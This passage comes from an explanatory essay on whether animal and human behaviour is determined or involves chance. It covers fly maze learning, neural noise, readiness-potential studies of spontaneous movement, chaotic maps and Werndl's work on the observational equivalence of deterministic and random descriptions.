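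This is the same quantity used in the U value for pigeons, but here it measures variety among individuals instead of among one animal's choices. Suppose the flies of one strain spend between 10% and 30% of their time in the green arm, and flies of another spend between 20% and 60%. If both strains fill their ten bins in the same proportions, they get the same score, even though the second strain's range is twice as wide. To compare the shapes of two distributions directly, the researchers used a divergence, Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i), which is 0 when the groups have the same proportion of flies in every bin.

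Among unshocked flies, the distributions were mostly close to a bell curve. Distributions among shocked flies more often had other shapes, and the difference between the two groups grew as the flies made more decisions. The shapes also differed more between strains when the flies had been learning, with an average divergence of 0.83 compared with 0.70. A strain's variability without shocks was only weakly correlated with its variability with shocks (0.23).

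The measure is rather fragile. The two most extreme flies in a group set the range, so a single odd fly can move all the bins. Each strain came from two vials, and the divergence between vials of the same strain was about 2, larger than the average between strains. This is probably because each vial supplied only 16 flies per group, too few to fill ten bins reliably. The absolute values therefore mean little, but the divergence between vials was about the same with and without shocks, so uneven rearing is unlikely to explain why shocked flies differed more in shape.

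The shocks themselves, apart from any learning, could also have made the shocked flies behave differently from the others. A yoked control, like the one in the pigeon experiments, would give other flies the same shocks regardless of where they went. Manna and colleagues argue that this would not work for individuals, because no two flies are alike enough to match, and pairing them at random would mix up sensitivity to shock with other differences between the flies. Instead, they checked whether flies that changed speed more when the shocks began did better or worse at the task, and found no correlation. The mutants with poor memory can feel shocks, yet they varied less than normal flies under the same conditions, which also suggests that learning contributed to the variation. A yoked group would still have been useful, because it could show whether shocks alone change the shape of a whole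 group's distribution.

### How one turn changes the next

The feedback is easiest to follow in the simulated flies that the researchers built. A simulated fly leaves each arm by turning right with probability ρ = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), where w is a number stored for that arm. If the turn leads to a shock, w changes by

w_new = w + η(y − ρ),

where y is 1 for a right turn and 0 for a left turn, and η is negative. (The full model adds a colour preference and lets the effect of shocks change as they accumulate.) Like the delta rule, this adjusts a stored number after each outcome, but the number here is a tendency to turn and not an estimate of value.

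Suppose two simulated flies have identical settings and start in the same blue arm, from which a right turn leads to the green arm and a left turn to the other blue one. Both have w = 0, so each turns right with a probability of 50%. By chance, the first fly turns right and gets a shock, and the second turns left and does not. If η is −0.8, the first fly's w falls to −0.4, and when it returns to that arm it will turn right only 40% of the time. The second fly's probability is still 50%, so the two will probably get their next shocks at different times and in different places, and each shock will change their later turns again.

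Something like this happened to the real flies when the shocks began. A fly in the green arm at that moment got a shock at once, while a fly in a blue arm got one only after its first wrong turn. Among unshocked flies, the distributions soon converged regardless of starting arm. Among shocked flies, the effect of the starting arm lasted over many decisions and was strongest in those that had at first preferred the green arm but ended up learning well.

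Manna and colleagues call this a butterfly effect, but they did not show that the differences grow exponentially, so their result is not evidence of chaos in the strict sense. The starting arm was also not entirely random, because strains preferred different colours. The researchers identified the good learners by how their behaviour changed during the task, so it is less surprising that this group's behaviour changed in a distinctive way.

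It is also unclear how long such differences last. The second simulated fly will eventually enter the green arm and learn what the first already knows, so further learning could make the two more alike. The test lasted only 20 minutes, and Manna and colleagues accept that the flies might have converged later. A difference should last longer when learning stops an animal from gathering more information. For example, an animal that never returns to a safe place after one bad experience there cannot find out that it is safe.

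### What the simulated flies needed

The researchers compared four versions of their model to find out how much each source of variation contributed. In the full version, strains differed, flies within a strain started with somewhat different settings, and all flies could learn. Each of the other three versions left out one of these features. The full version fitted the real flies best, followed by the one without learning and then the one without differences between strains. The version in which all flies of a strain started out identical fitted them very poorly.

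Those simulated flies could still turn at random and learn from what happened, but in this model that was not enough to make identical flies as different as real ones. The real flies must therefore have differed before the task began, as the newborn fish did.

Learning had a much smaller effect than either genes or these earlier differences, and for some strains it seemed not to matter. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that learning is a "fundamental driver" of individuality. But simulated flies without learning did not change over the 20 minutes as real flies did. They also did not reproduce the unusual shapes of the shocked flies' distributions, even though the model included the immediate effect of a shock on how soon a fly left an arm. Only simulated flies that could learn by reinforcement produced those shapes, although all their starting settings came from bell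 curves.

### Was the upbringing really the same?

No two animals have exactly the same upbringing. Bierbach and colleagues mention slight differences in water temperature, smells and the location of live prey. Laskowski and colleagues could not rule out that their fish had different experiences in the hours between birth and the move to the experimental tanks. The flies lived in vials with many others before the test, so some may have been jostled or courted more than others. Each group of flies also contained equal numbers of males and females, which are not genetically identical, although the average effect of the shocks was similar in both sexes. Even identical human twins differ by about five early mutations on average, according to Plomin.

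*A reaction norm perspective on reproducibility* explains why such small differences might matter. Once an experimenter has removed the large causes of variation, the remaining variation must come from smaller ones, and many small effects can add up. With feedback, even one small difference could grow.

Some evidence suggests that small differences in surroundings do not explain everything. If they had produced most of the variation in Gärtner's animals, the much larger differences in the wild should have produced more variation, and they did not. Experience had very little time to affect the newborn fish, and the two sides of a fly's brain share the same upbringing. None of this proves that irreducible chance was involved, since developmental noise may itself be deterministic.

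The objection protects determinism, because animals that differed in any detail were never in the same complete state, but it helps Skinner less. If a slightly warmer corner of the tank made one fish bolder, its surroundings influenced its behaviour, but not through the consequences of anything it had done. A defender could add every such detail to the list of causes, but an experimenter could then never hold them all constant, and no result could count against the theory. Chomsky made the same criticism of stimuli that Skinner identified only after hearing the response.

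### When chance helps to produce the history

A behaviourist can accept nearly everything in the fly experiment. If a fly avoids the green arm because it received a shock there, its history explains its behaviour. The explanation is also causal, since giving another fly the same shock would make it more likely to avoid the arm too.

But the fly's own turns helped to produce that history. The experimenters set the green arm to give shocks, but when each fly received them depended on its movements. Explaining the history therefore requires explaining the turns, and the first turn happened before any shock in the maze could influence it. Skinner's standard case has the same problem, because a rat has to press the lever for some other reason before food can reinforce pressing.

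"History determines behaviour" can therefore mean two things. The first is that an animal's complete record up to now, together with its genes and present surroundings, fixes what it does next. Manna and colleagues did not test this, because no two of their flies had the same record. The simulated flies that fitted the data best turn partly at random, but that randomness could stand for unmeasured causes. The second meaning is that an experimenter who sets the genes, the upbringing and the rule for rewards and shocks settles what the animal will do. The fish and fly results count against this, as far as experimenters can make such conditions equal. Experimenters could predict that most strains would learn to avoid the green arm, but not which flies would learn it late or hardly at all.

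The feedback also makes it harder to divide the E of twin studies into experience and noise. Suppose one twin happens to sit next to a keen musician on the first day of school and takes up the violin, while the other does not. Years of lessons then make the twins different. Removing either the chance or the experience would have prevented the difference, so we can't assign a percentage of it to each. Similarly, an accidental starting position had a lasting effect only in the flies that could receive shocks.

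## Recordings of nervous systems, and of behaviour in constant surroundings

Clones raised alike still behave differently, and the same fish swims further on one day than on another. If differences in the surroundings do not explain all of this variation, some of it must start inside the animal. Researchers have looked for its source by recording nerve cells and by recording the behaviour of whole animals in constant surroundings.

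### From a channel to a movement

A nerve cell, or neuron, signals by firing spikes, brief electrical pulses that occur when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold. The voltage depends on ion channels, proteins in the membrane that let charged atoms through when open. According to *Systematic analysis of the contributions of stochastic voltage gated channels* (2014), thermal agitation (the constant jostling of molecules) makes a channel jump between open and closed, and each jump takes less than a microsecond. The voltage changes the probability that a channel will open but does not determine exactly when it opens.

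More randomness enters at the synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to the next. A spike arriving there may or may not release a packet of chemical transmitter. *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (2019) explains that release depends on a series of chance events involving too few molecules for the randomness to average out. Even when a packet is released, its effect on the receiving neuron varies.

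Random variation is proportionally larger when fewer molecules or synapses are involved. If 10,000 channels are each open half the time, independently of one another, then about 5,000 are open at any moment, with a standard deviation of 50, or 1%. If a signal arrives through ten synapses that each release transmitter half the time, then five release it on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.6, or 32%. This fits the 2017 finding: *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding* ranks synaptic noise as the largest source of unpredictable fluctuation in a neuron of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) and channel noise as the second largest.

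Whether a fluctuation matters depends on how close the neuron is to its threshold. Suppose the voltage fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1 millivolt. If an input takes the average voltage 5 millivolts above the threshold, the neuron will almost always fire. If the input leaves it half a millivolt short, the voltage will be above the threshold about 31% of the time, and whether the neuron fires will depend largely on chance fluctuations. A spike can help push other neurons over their thresholds, including those that make muscles contract. The muscles add noise too, because the force they produce varies.

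Not all of the variation in spikes is molecular noise of this kind. Cortical neurons respond quite reliably when an experimenter injects current straight into the cell body, so much of their usual variability must come from their inputs, some of which may carry signals from parts of the brain that nobody was recording. Recent events can also look like noise. In *Spike Timing and Reliability in Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* (2007), background noise made neurons' spikes less precisely timed. About half of the lost precision was still missing when the experimenters presented the noise only before the input, because the earlier noise had changed the state of the channels. An observer who knew what had happened to the neuron over the last fifth of a second might therefore have predicted its spikes better.

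### When averaging removes the noise

A movement involves a great many neurons, and if their random errors were independent, averaging would largely cancel them. If each neuron's error had a standard deviation of 1, the error of the average of 100 neurons would have a standard deviation of 1/√100, or 0.1. With 10,000 neurons it would be 0.01.

But neurons that receive some of the same inputs also share some of the same errors. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the average of n neurons is

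√[(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n].

If the errors of 100 neurons have a pairwise correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation of their average is √0.109, or 0.33, times that of a single neuron, more than three times the figure for independent errors. Adding more neurons hardly helps, because the ratio never falls below √0.1, about 0.32. Molecular noise can therefore persist in the average of a large population if it enters early enough for many neurons to share it.

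Shared noise of this kind may affect when rats act. *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* (Mazzucato, 2022) describes an experiment in which a rat put its nose into a port and waited for a tone that came at an unpredictable time. The rat got a large drink of water if it stayed until the tone and a small one if it left early. Groups of neurons in the secondary motor cortex, which helps to plan movements, went through a reliable sequence of firing patterns. Particular patterns reliably came before particular actions, but the duration of each pattern varied a lot from trial to trial.

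Mazzucato explains this with a model in which each pattern is fairly stable until a fluctuation, caused by noise that many neurons share, moves the network to the next one. The model accounts for the mixture of fixed order and variable timing, but the source of the noise is an assumption. Mazzucato defines the random part of behaviour as whatever no readily measurable variable explains, so it could still have causes that are hard to measure.

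### A fly with nothing to react to

Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, tried to learn about the source of variation from behaviour alone. They glued a fruit fly to a small hook and let it fly on the spot for 30 minutes inside a plain white drum. The fly could not rotate, but a meter recorded how strongly it tried to turn. Nothing the fly did changed what it saw, but it still made sudden attempts to turn, like the sharp turns of a fly in free flight, at very irregular intervals.

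The researchers recorded 13 flies in the white drum and two groups of 13 that could control the rotation of a patterned drum. They then tested increasingly complex random processes.

- If turns came at random at a constant average rate, like clicks from a Geiger counter, long gaps between them would be rare. The flies had too many long gaps.
- If the rate itself changed at random, long gaps would be more common, as they were in the flies. In a process of this kind, however, the order of the gaps carries no information, so shuffling them should make no difference. The researchers calculated a measure that depends on the order and compared each fly's record with 1,000 shuffled copies. Shuffling made a difference for the flies but not for the simulated process.
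- A chain of ten random processes, each setting the rate of the next, can produce gaps that depend on earlier gaps. The dependence in the best version was still weaker than in the flies.

Maye and colleagues next tried to forecast the flies' behaviour. They split each record in half and predicted what would follow a stretch of the second half from what had followed stretches of the first. In the simplest version, every stretch of the first half counts equally, which amounts to fitting one straight-line rule to the whole record. Raising a setting called θ (theta) gives more weight to the stretches that most resemble the current one, which allows a different rule for each kind of situation.

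The logistic map, a simple formula that produces chaos, shows why this helps. If the current value is y, the next is 3.9 × y × (1 − y). A value of 0.1 leads to 0.351, 0.5 leads to 0.975, and 0.9 leads to 0.351 again. No single straight line can describe this rise and fall, but a separate line for each small range of y can forecast the next value well. If forecasts improve as θ rises, the process is nonlinear, meaning that a change in its present state does not always have a proportional effect on what comes next.

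Forecasts for the flies improved as θ rose from zero. The improvement was only slight for the gaps between turns, and even the best forecasts of the gaps were poor. Forecasts of the continuous turning force were considerably better. The researchers concluded that the result ruled out every essentially random explanation and that a nonlinear process in the fly's brain starts the turns.

The first half of this conclusion is too strong. A process can be nonlinear and also involve chance at every step. When the researchers checked their method on the logistic map with added random noise, the forecasts still improved with θ. The test can therefore detect nonlinear structure in the presence of noise, but it cannot rule out noise or identify its source. Maye and colleagues do accept that noise contributes to the flies' behaviour.

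They also failed to build a simulated fly that matched real flies in both its turning and its nonlinearity. Their simulation had three connected nonlinear units, one of which activated the other two to produce left and right turns. With one group of settings, its turning looked like a fly's, but the forecasting test found no sign of nonlinearity. The test did find nonlinearity when the settings made the units unstable, but the turning then no longer looked like a fly's. This suggests that nonlinear parts alone are not enough to produce both features, and the actual mechanism remains unknown.

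Maye and colleagues wrote that their result "falsifies the notion of behavioral determinism", although they thought the process that started the flies' turns was largely deterministic. They were arguing against the idea that every act is a response to a stimulus. In the terms used here, the experiment showed that the flies were hard to predict, but it gave no evidence against determinism.

The result is only a mild problem for Skinner, who never claimed that a stimulus triggers each operant act the way a puff of air triggers a blink. But during the half hour, the fly's genes and upbringing did not change, its surroundings barely changed, and its turns had no visible consequences. These factors can explain why it turned at one moment and not two seconds later only if some process inside the fly was also changing its state.

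### Brains that turn variability up and down

Songbirds have a brain circuit that increases variation in their song, which we would not expect if variation were only a fault. A young zebra finch learns to sing by copying an adult, and its early attempts vary a great deal, like a baby's babbling. In 2005, Bence Ölveczky, Aaron Andalman and Michale Fee used drugs to temporarily silence LMAN, a small region in the forebrain, in young finches. The birds could still sing, but their songs immediately became much more alike from one attempt to the next.

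Adult males sing more precisely to a female than when they are alone. Mimi Kao and Michael Brainard reported in 2006 that after damage to LMAN, the birds sing precisely in both situations, so signals from LMAN must add much of the usual variation. This is stronger evidence of causation than a recording would be, because the experimenters changed the brain and the behaviour changed with it. The experiment doesn't show whether the variation begins in LMAN or reaches it from elsewhere, or whether chance is involved.

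Rewards can also regulate variability. In *Adaptive Regulation of Motor Variability* (2019), Ashesh Dhawale and colleagues trained rats to make quick forelimb movements for a reward and recorded millions of attempts. A rat's movements became more varied when its recent attempts had gone badly and more consistent when they had gone well. The strength of this effect changed more slowly, depending on how uncertain the rat was about which movements would be rewarded. In simulations, this strategy earned more reward than keeping the variability constant.

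Pigeons' pecking also became more varied when food stopped, but the rats adjusted their variation from moment to moment while rewards continued. As with the pigeons on lag schedules, a rat's recent rewards predict how varied its next few movements will be much better than they predict any single movement.

### Brain activity before a choice

The best-known recordings in people concern movements made for no particular reason. In the 1980s, the physiologist Benjamin Libet asked volunteers to watch a dot going round a clock face and to move a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it. Afterwards they reported where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp showed a slow build-up of voltage, called the readiness potential, which began at least 300 milliseconds before the reported urge. Many people took this to mean that the brain initiates the movement before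 the person decides to move.

The readiness potential carries little information about which movement a person will choose, so Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008), in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, gave people a choice between a left and a right button. The participants watched letters that changed every half second, pressed either button when they felt the urge, and then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. A scanner measured blood flow in the brain, which lags neural activity by a few seconds. The researchers analysed data from 12 people, selected partly because they used both buttons about equally often without being told to.

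A computer program learned to distinguish the patterns of activity that came before left and right presses. Patterns in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, gave some information about the choice seven seconds before the reported decision. Because changes in blood flow lag behind neural activity, the relevant activity may have occurred up to ten seconds before the decision.

The predictions were only a little better than guessing. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* puts the accuracy of such predictions at 55–60%, compared with 50% by chance. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner and reached 57% just before the reported decision, at the most predictive spot in the frontopolar cortex.

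Even that figure may overstate how well the method predicts single choices. Bode and colleagues estimated one pattern from all the left presses in a five-minute run and another from all the right presses, then trained the program on nine runs and tested it on the tenth. A run contained about 11 presses, so each pattern usually combined several, and a single press would probably be harder to classify.

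A person's earlier choices might also predict the next one about as well, for example if the person switches buttons on 57% of presses. Bode and colleagues checked whether the order of presses looked random and found a significant departure from randomness in only one of 110 runs. They acknowledged that the runs were too short for this check to reveal much, so it could easily have missed a weak habit. To find out what the scanner adds, researchers would need to predict each choice from the earlier ones, then test whether including the brain recording improves the prediction.

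Recordings from electrodes inside patients' brains have allowed more accurate predictions that a movement was coming, with more than 80% accuracy 700 milliseconds before the patients reported deciding. But these recordings were used to predict that someone was about to move, not which hand they would use, and the predictions came much closer to the movement.

### Random fluctuations that look like preparation

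Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that much of the readiness potential is not preparation at all. They modelled a quantity x, representing activity in the brain's movement system, that changes in small steps of time Δt:

x_new = x + (I − kx)Δt + noise.

The constant I pushes x upwards and represents the general demand to move at some point. The leak k pulls x back, more strongly the higher x is. The person moves when x reaches a threshold. Without noise, x would level off at I/k. With the settings that Schurger and colleagues used, this level was slightly below the threshold, so x could cross it only with a random fluctuation.

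Averaging can make such fluctuations look like a plan. If a river's level goes up and down unpredictably and we average the levels over the hours before each flood, the average will rise steadily towards the flood, because we chose only periods that ended in one. Researchers calculate the readiness potential in the same way, by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging the activity that came before it.

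Schurger and colleagues chose the model's settings to fit how long people waited before moving. With the same settings, the model also reproduced the shape of the readiness potential very closely. They then tested a new prediction by sometimes interrupting people with a click and having them press as soon as they heard it. If activity is always fluctuating, some clicks will come when it is already near the threshold, and people should respond faster to those clicks. The fastest responses did follow a stronger negative voltage, which had begun before the click. Participants could not have been preparing for the click, because they did not know when it would come.

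This is good evidence that a build-up of voltage need not mean the brain has already decided, but weaker evidence that random fluctuations produce the build-up. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, point out that nobody has directly measured the fluctuations the model requires. They show that a different model fits about as well, in which chance sets a starting level and a speed at the beginning of each trial, and activity then rises in a straight line with no further noise. This alternative also explains the faster responses to clicks, since a click that comes late in the rise leaves less distance to cover.

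Bogler and colleagues also object to descriptions of the original model as driven by noise. Over many simulated trials, the constant push contributes far more towards the threshold than the noise, which averages out at zero. But the push is the same on every trial, so within the model, noise explains all of the difference when the model moves after four seconds on one trial and nine on the next. Both descriptions are correct, but only the noise description matters for predicting when somebody will move.

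### Newer tests of the accumulator model

Schurger revised the model in 2018, in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, because the present value of brain noise depends on its past values. A slow upward drift therefore tends to last for a while. With the new settings, I is 0.1 and k is 0.6, so x would level off at about 0.167 without noise. Bogler and colleagues note that the threshold is only 0.126. In this version, then, the person would eventually move even without noise, and the fluctuations only make the movement earlier or later.

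Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, found a pattern that the original model did not predict. Participants waited for a target to appear on a screen. In some blocks they could skip ahead when they liked, and in others they skipped when instructed. Voltage varied less from trial to trial before both kinds of skip, but the decrease was larger when people chose the moment themselves. The model could reproduce this if its noise decreased before a self-chosen movement. That would make the process leading to such movements more orderly than simply waiting for a chance fluctuation.

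In 2025, *Probing for intentions* tested the older view that the readiness potential begins after an unconscious decision. The researchers interrupted people and asked whether they had been preparing to move. If the early build-up of the readiness potential reflected such preparation, it should have been larger when people answered yes. It was not, which counts against the older view. An accumulator model can explain the result, provided people base their answers on some feature of brain activity largely unrelated to the early build-up.

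*Distinct motor preparatory signals correlate with coarse vs fine control* (Seghezzi, Parés-Pujolràs and Haggard, 2026) describes a harder test of the model, which rewarded people for their timing. In a farming game, 25 participants learned when to press a key to harvest a plant. The best waiting time varied between blocks, from 2.25 to 7.25 seconds. Some blocks required precise timing to earn a bonus reliably, while others allowed a wide range of times.

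The simplest way for the model to produce quicker movements is to increase the constant push, which also makes the build-up steeper. But the slope of the readiness potential did not differ significantly between short and long waits. Seghezzi and colleagues could account for this by letting activity start closer to the threshold when people had to act soon. Beta power, the strength of a rhythm over the movement areas, fitted this idea. It was higher at the start of trials with longer waits but fell to about the same level by the time of every press. This evidence was moderate because the difference was significant when the researchers sorted trials by how long people actually waited, but not when they sorted them by the target time.

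The slope did become steeper once people had learned a precise time. In the researchers' simulations, this happened when the push grew stronger near the learned time, which reduced the influence of noise. They presented the simulations as a proof of concept and did not test them against rival models. Still, the experiment suggests that the influence of noise depends on a person's reinforcement history. Rewards for good timing can reduce that influence, much as rewards for novelty made the pigeons' choices more varied.

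### Earlier causes and determinism

Libet's and Soon's recordings show that brain activity related to a movement begins before people report deciding, but not that this activity causes the movement. Frontopolar activity might influence which button someone presses, or it might be a sign of some other process that influences the choice. Researchers could test this by changing the activity and seeing whether the choices change, as the songbird experimenters did with LMAN. Libet's volunteers had also agreed to move before the recording began, as *The performance of mind* (2026) points out, so only the exact timing was left to decide.

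If further experiments did show that a certain pattern of activity raises the chance of a right press from 50% to 57%, the choice would have an earlier, unconscious cause but would not be determined, just as radium causes a Geiger counter to click without determining when. According to *The six capacities of responsible autonomy* (2026), Libet's result encouraged the scepticism about free will that rests on determinism, but even a much earlier brain signal that predicted every movement perfectly would show only that the matter was settled by then, and chance could have settled it.

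The two models of the readiness potential illustrate this. In the model with a straight rise, the starting level and speed determine the rest of the trial, so an observer who could measure both would know exactly when the person would move. Yet those two values might have come from irreducible chance a moment before. In Schurger's model, an observer who cannot predict the noise cannot be sure of the outcome until the threshold is crossed, but the noise might come from other brain processes that are fully determined. Bogler and colleagues accept that it may be very hard to find out whether the fluctuations are really random or only seem so.

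Similarly, when physiologists call the opening of ion channels random, they mean that the voltage and the other things they can measure let them predict only the probability that a channel will open. The motion of the molecules may still be deterministic.

For predicting behaviour, it matters more whether recordings add information beyond an animal's history. In another experiment with waiting rats, which Bogler and colleagues discuss, the activity of some neurons predicted how long a rat would wait, often around the start of the trial or even before it. Those neurons may have reflected the outcomes of the last few trials, in which case a good record of the rat's rewards would predict its waiting equally well. Or they may have reflected a difference that the record leaves out. An experimenter could test this by checking whether adding the recordings improves predictions made from the rewards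 alone.

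## Whether data can tell chance from hidden causes

Every experiment so far has left some variation unexplained, and none could show whether it came from chance or from unmeasured causes. Simple mathematics shows why better instruments can only partly help.

### The doubling map

Take a number x that is at least 0 and less than 1. Double it, and if the result is 1 or more, subtract 1. Then do the same to the new number, and keep going. Mathematicians call this rule the doubling map:

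x_new = 2x mod 1.

Starting from 0.3, the rule gives 0.6, then 0.2 (1.2 minus 1), 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 again. Each number has exactly one successor, so the rule is deterministic.

Now suppose an observer cannot see x and can only record L when it is below one half and R otherwise. From 0.3, the record begins LRLLRR. In binary, 0.3 begins 0.010011, which is the same string with 0 for L and 1 for R. They match because doubling a binary number moves every digit one place to the left, as multiplying by ten does with decimals, and subtracting 1 removes a 1 that has crossed the point. Each step therefore brings the next digit of the starting number to the place just after the point, and that digit determines whether the observer records L or R.

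If the starting number is random, with all values equally likely, the record is statistically identical to tosses of a fair coin. For example, the numbers whose binary digits begin 010 run from 0.25 up to 0.375, which is one eighth of the range, and the chance of tossing tails, heads, tails is also one eighth. The two probabilities match for every string of any length, so no statistical test of the record, including those that Neuringer's students learned to pass, could distinguish the two processes.

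All the unpredictability comes from the starting number, and the rule only reveals that number's digits one at a time. An ordinary computer typically stores x to about 53 binary digits, so after fifty-odd doublings the digits run out and it produces only zeros from then on.

### How far ahead an observer can see

An observer who can measure x does better for a while. If a measurement gives the first 20 binary digits of x, it locates x to within 2^−20, or about one part in a million. The observer then knows the current letter and the next 19. After that the measurement is useless, because the error has doubled at each step and now covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

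Halving the measurement error gives one more binary digit, which extends the forecast by one step. Making the measurement a thousand times more precise extends it by only about ten steps. In general, if the error is δ, the forecast horizon (the number of steps for which a forecast is useful) is about log₂(1/δ).

If some process in an animal's brain doubled errors every tenth of a second, a measurement accurate to one part in a million would allow a forecast two seconds ahead. Forecasting one minute ahead would require a measurement accurate to 600 binary digits, or about 180 decimal places. The doubling rate is invented, but it shows how an animal could be completely determined and still be unpredictable a minute ahead with any real instrument.

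The horizon for the doubling map is easy to calculate because the rule is known. *Dual Computational Horizons* (2025) sketches a proof that no consistent reasoning program can calculate how long its own forecasts will stay accurate in every chaotic deterministic environment. Such a program may still be able to do so in many of them.

### Losing determinism by coarse-graining

Recording L or R is a form of coarse-graining, since each letter covers infinitely many values of x. Both 0.2 and 0.3 count as L, but 0.2 leads to 0.4, which is L again, and 0.3 leads to 0.6, which is R. The current letter therefore doesn't determine the next one, even though the underlying system is deterministic. This indeterminacy comes from the categories as well as from the observer's ignorance, because someone who knew x exactly would still agree that L is followed by R half the time.

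Coarse-graining does not always have this effect. Krumm and Müller (2021) point out in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* that astronomers can predict a gas planet's orbit very well without following its molecules. The result depends on whether the broad categories keep the details that affect what happens next.

When they do not, an observer can sometimes recover the lost details from the past. Nolland (2025), in *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts*, divides the range of the doubling map unevenly into A (below one third) and B (everything else). If the current value, x, is in B, the chance that the next value will be in A is one quarter. If the observer also knows that the previous value was in A, the chance rises to one half, and if it was in B, the chance falls to one sixth. The rule uses only the current value, but the past helps because it indicates roughly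 where in B that value lies.

An animal's reinforcement history may help a psychologist in the same way, by standing in for an unmeasured present state of the brain. But it need not contain all the missing information. With the letters L and R, the past record does not help at all, because it consists of digits that have already passed.

### Two descriptions of the same data

In *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, Werndl (2009) calls a deterministic system and a random process observationally equivalent if they give the same probabilities for every sequence of observations.

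Her first result starts from a deterministic system. It requires that:

- the observer can distinguish only a finite number of values, as with any real instrument;
- the probabilities of the system's possible states stay the same as it runs;
- no part of the range of states, apart from trivial cases, returns exactly to itself after some number of steps.

Under these conditions, no matter how precise the instrument is, there is at least one reading after which the next is uncertain. The observations therefore form a random process in which some probabilities are neither 0 nor 1. A clock hand that jumps between twelve positions does not meet the last condition, and neither do many mechanical systems taken as a whole. Two hard balls bouncing in a box, which physicists use as a simple model of a gas, meet all three.

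The system doesn't have to be chaotic. Suppose a pointer moves round a dial by the same irrational fraction of a turn at each step. Two pointers that start close together stay equally close, but if an observer records only which of ten sectors the pointer is in, the same sector will sometimes be followed by one sector and sometimes by another. Here, unlike with L and R, a long record would locate the pointer more and more precisely and remove nearly all of the uncertainty about the next sector.

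Conversely, the second result shows that a deterministic system can produce the same observations, with the same probabilities, as any random process of the kind Werndl treats, which means any process governed by probabilities. The system's state is the complete list of the process's outcomes, past and future. Its law is to move one place along the list at each step, and the observer sees only the current entry. Applied to a pigeon, this would mean that the bird hatches with a list of every peck it will ever make. Nobody would propose this as biology, and Werndl calls the construction "a cheat", but no record of pecks could refute it.

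Less contrived deterministic systems can also reproduce some random processes. Certain models in Newtonian mechanics, such as a ball bouncing off convex obstacles, can produce exactly the sequences of a coin or a die when an observer looks at them coarsely enough. Werndl's *Determinism and Indeterminism* describes how the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov hoped to separate deterministic from random models in science by the rate at which they produce new information. The attempt failed because many deterministic models also produce new information, such as the doubling map, which yields one binary digit per step, as a fair coin does.

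Finer observation rules out some random processes. If an observer of the doubling map records two binary digits instead of one, 01 can only lead to 10 or 11, so successive readings are no longer independent. But a different random process, in which 01 leads to 10 or 11 with equal probability, fits these readings perfectly. Werndl proved that for a class of chaotic systems, a random process whose next outcome depends only on the present one can match the system to any precision an observer chooses. Finding structure in the turns of the tethered flies therefore could not rule out chance.

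### Can other evidence break the tie?

In 1998, the philosopher John Winnie argued that an observer could still find good inductive evidence for an underlying deterministic system. The observer would have such evidence if each improvement in the instruments split the old categories into smaller ones and the new readings again looked random, but on a smaller scale.

Werndl (2012), in *Evidence for the Deterministic or the Indeterministic Description?*, accepts the argument if there is in principle no limit to how precise observations can be, but it fails for the observations that are possible now. Suppose x has only 30 binary digits, and chance supplies a new last digit at every step. An observer whose instruments improve from 5 digits to 10 and then to 20 will see exactly the pattern Winnie describes, although the process is random.

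Werndl thinks that indirect evidence can nevertheless favour one description. Data from animal breeders support Darwin's theory of natural selection because artificial and natural selection fall under the same general theory. Similarly, the success of Newton's mechanics with other moving bodies supports the deterministic model of two balls in a box. A random model that fits the balls equally well but follows from no established theory lacks that support. Indirect evidence can also favour chance, if a well-confirmed theory implies the random model instead.

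This seems right as a way of choosing between models, but it is a less reliable guide to what the world is actually like. Physicists in 1850 had excellent indirect evidence for deterministic models of nearly everything, but the theory behind that evidence turned out to be wrong about atoms. The theories most relevant to behaviour describe ion channels and synapses, usually in terms of probabilities. They support including chance in a model of a neuron, but they do not show that the chance is irreducible.

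Werndl also points out that two descriptions need not conflict if they concern different levels. A gas may be deterministic at the level of its molecules and random at the level of temperature and pressure. Similarly, a psychologist's model of choices as random and a physicist's model of the brain as deterministic could both be correct.

Nolland asks whether the distinction between determinism and indeterminism belongs to our models or to the world. The information that selects the actual course of events is all in the starting state of a deterministic model, whereas in a random model it is spread over the outcomes as they occur. Neither model explains why this course of events happened rather than an equally probable one. Nolland proposes that we should believe most firmly in whatever all the adequate models share, such as the probabilities of different observable histories. We can then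 remain agnostic about which model is right, and even about whether the distinction is a fundamental one in nature.

The first kind of agnosticism follows from Werndl's results. The second is harder to accept. If exactly the same state occurred twice, a system with infinitely many digits would behave the same way both times, while one that receives new digits by chance might not. This difference would exist even if nobody could ever test for it. Nolland allows that there may be a fact of the matter and that finer observations may distinguish the two. The paper also warns against inferring from scientific regularities that human action is completely determined, which is close to the step Skinner took when he presented determinism as something scientific analysis gradually reveals.

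### Why quantum physics does not settle it

Quantum mechanics predicts only the probability that an atom will decay in the next minute, and physicists disagree about whether the underlying process is random. In David Bohm's version, particles always have definite positions and follow deterministic paths, which we cannot know exactly. In collapse theories, the state of a system jumps at random. In Hugh Everett's version, every possible outcome occurs on its own branch of a universe that evolves deterministically. All three reproduce the results of existing experiments, although some collapse theories predict small deviations that future experiments might detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* reports that there is no agreement on whether determinism is true, or even on whether anyone could know.

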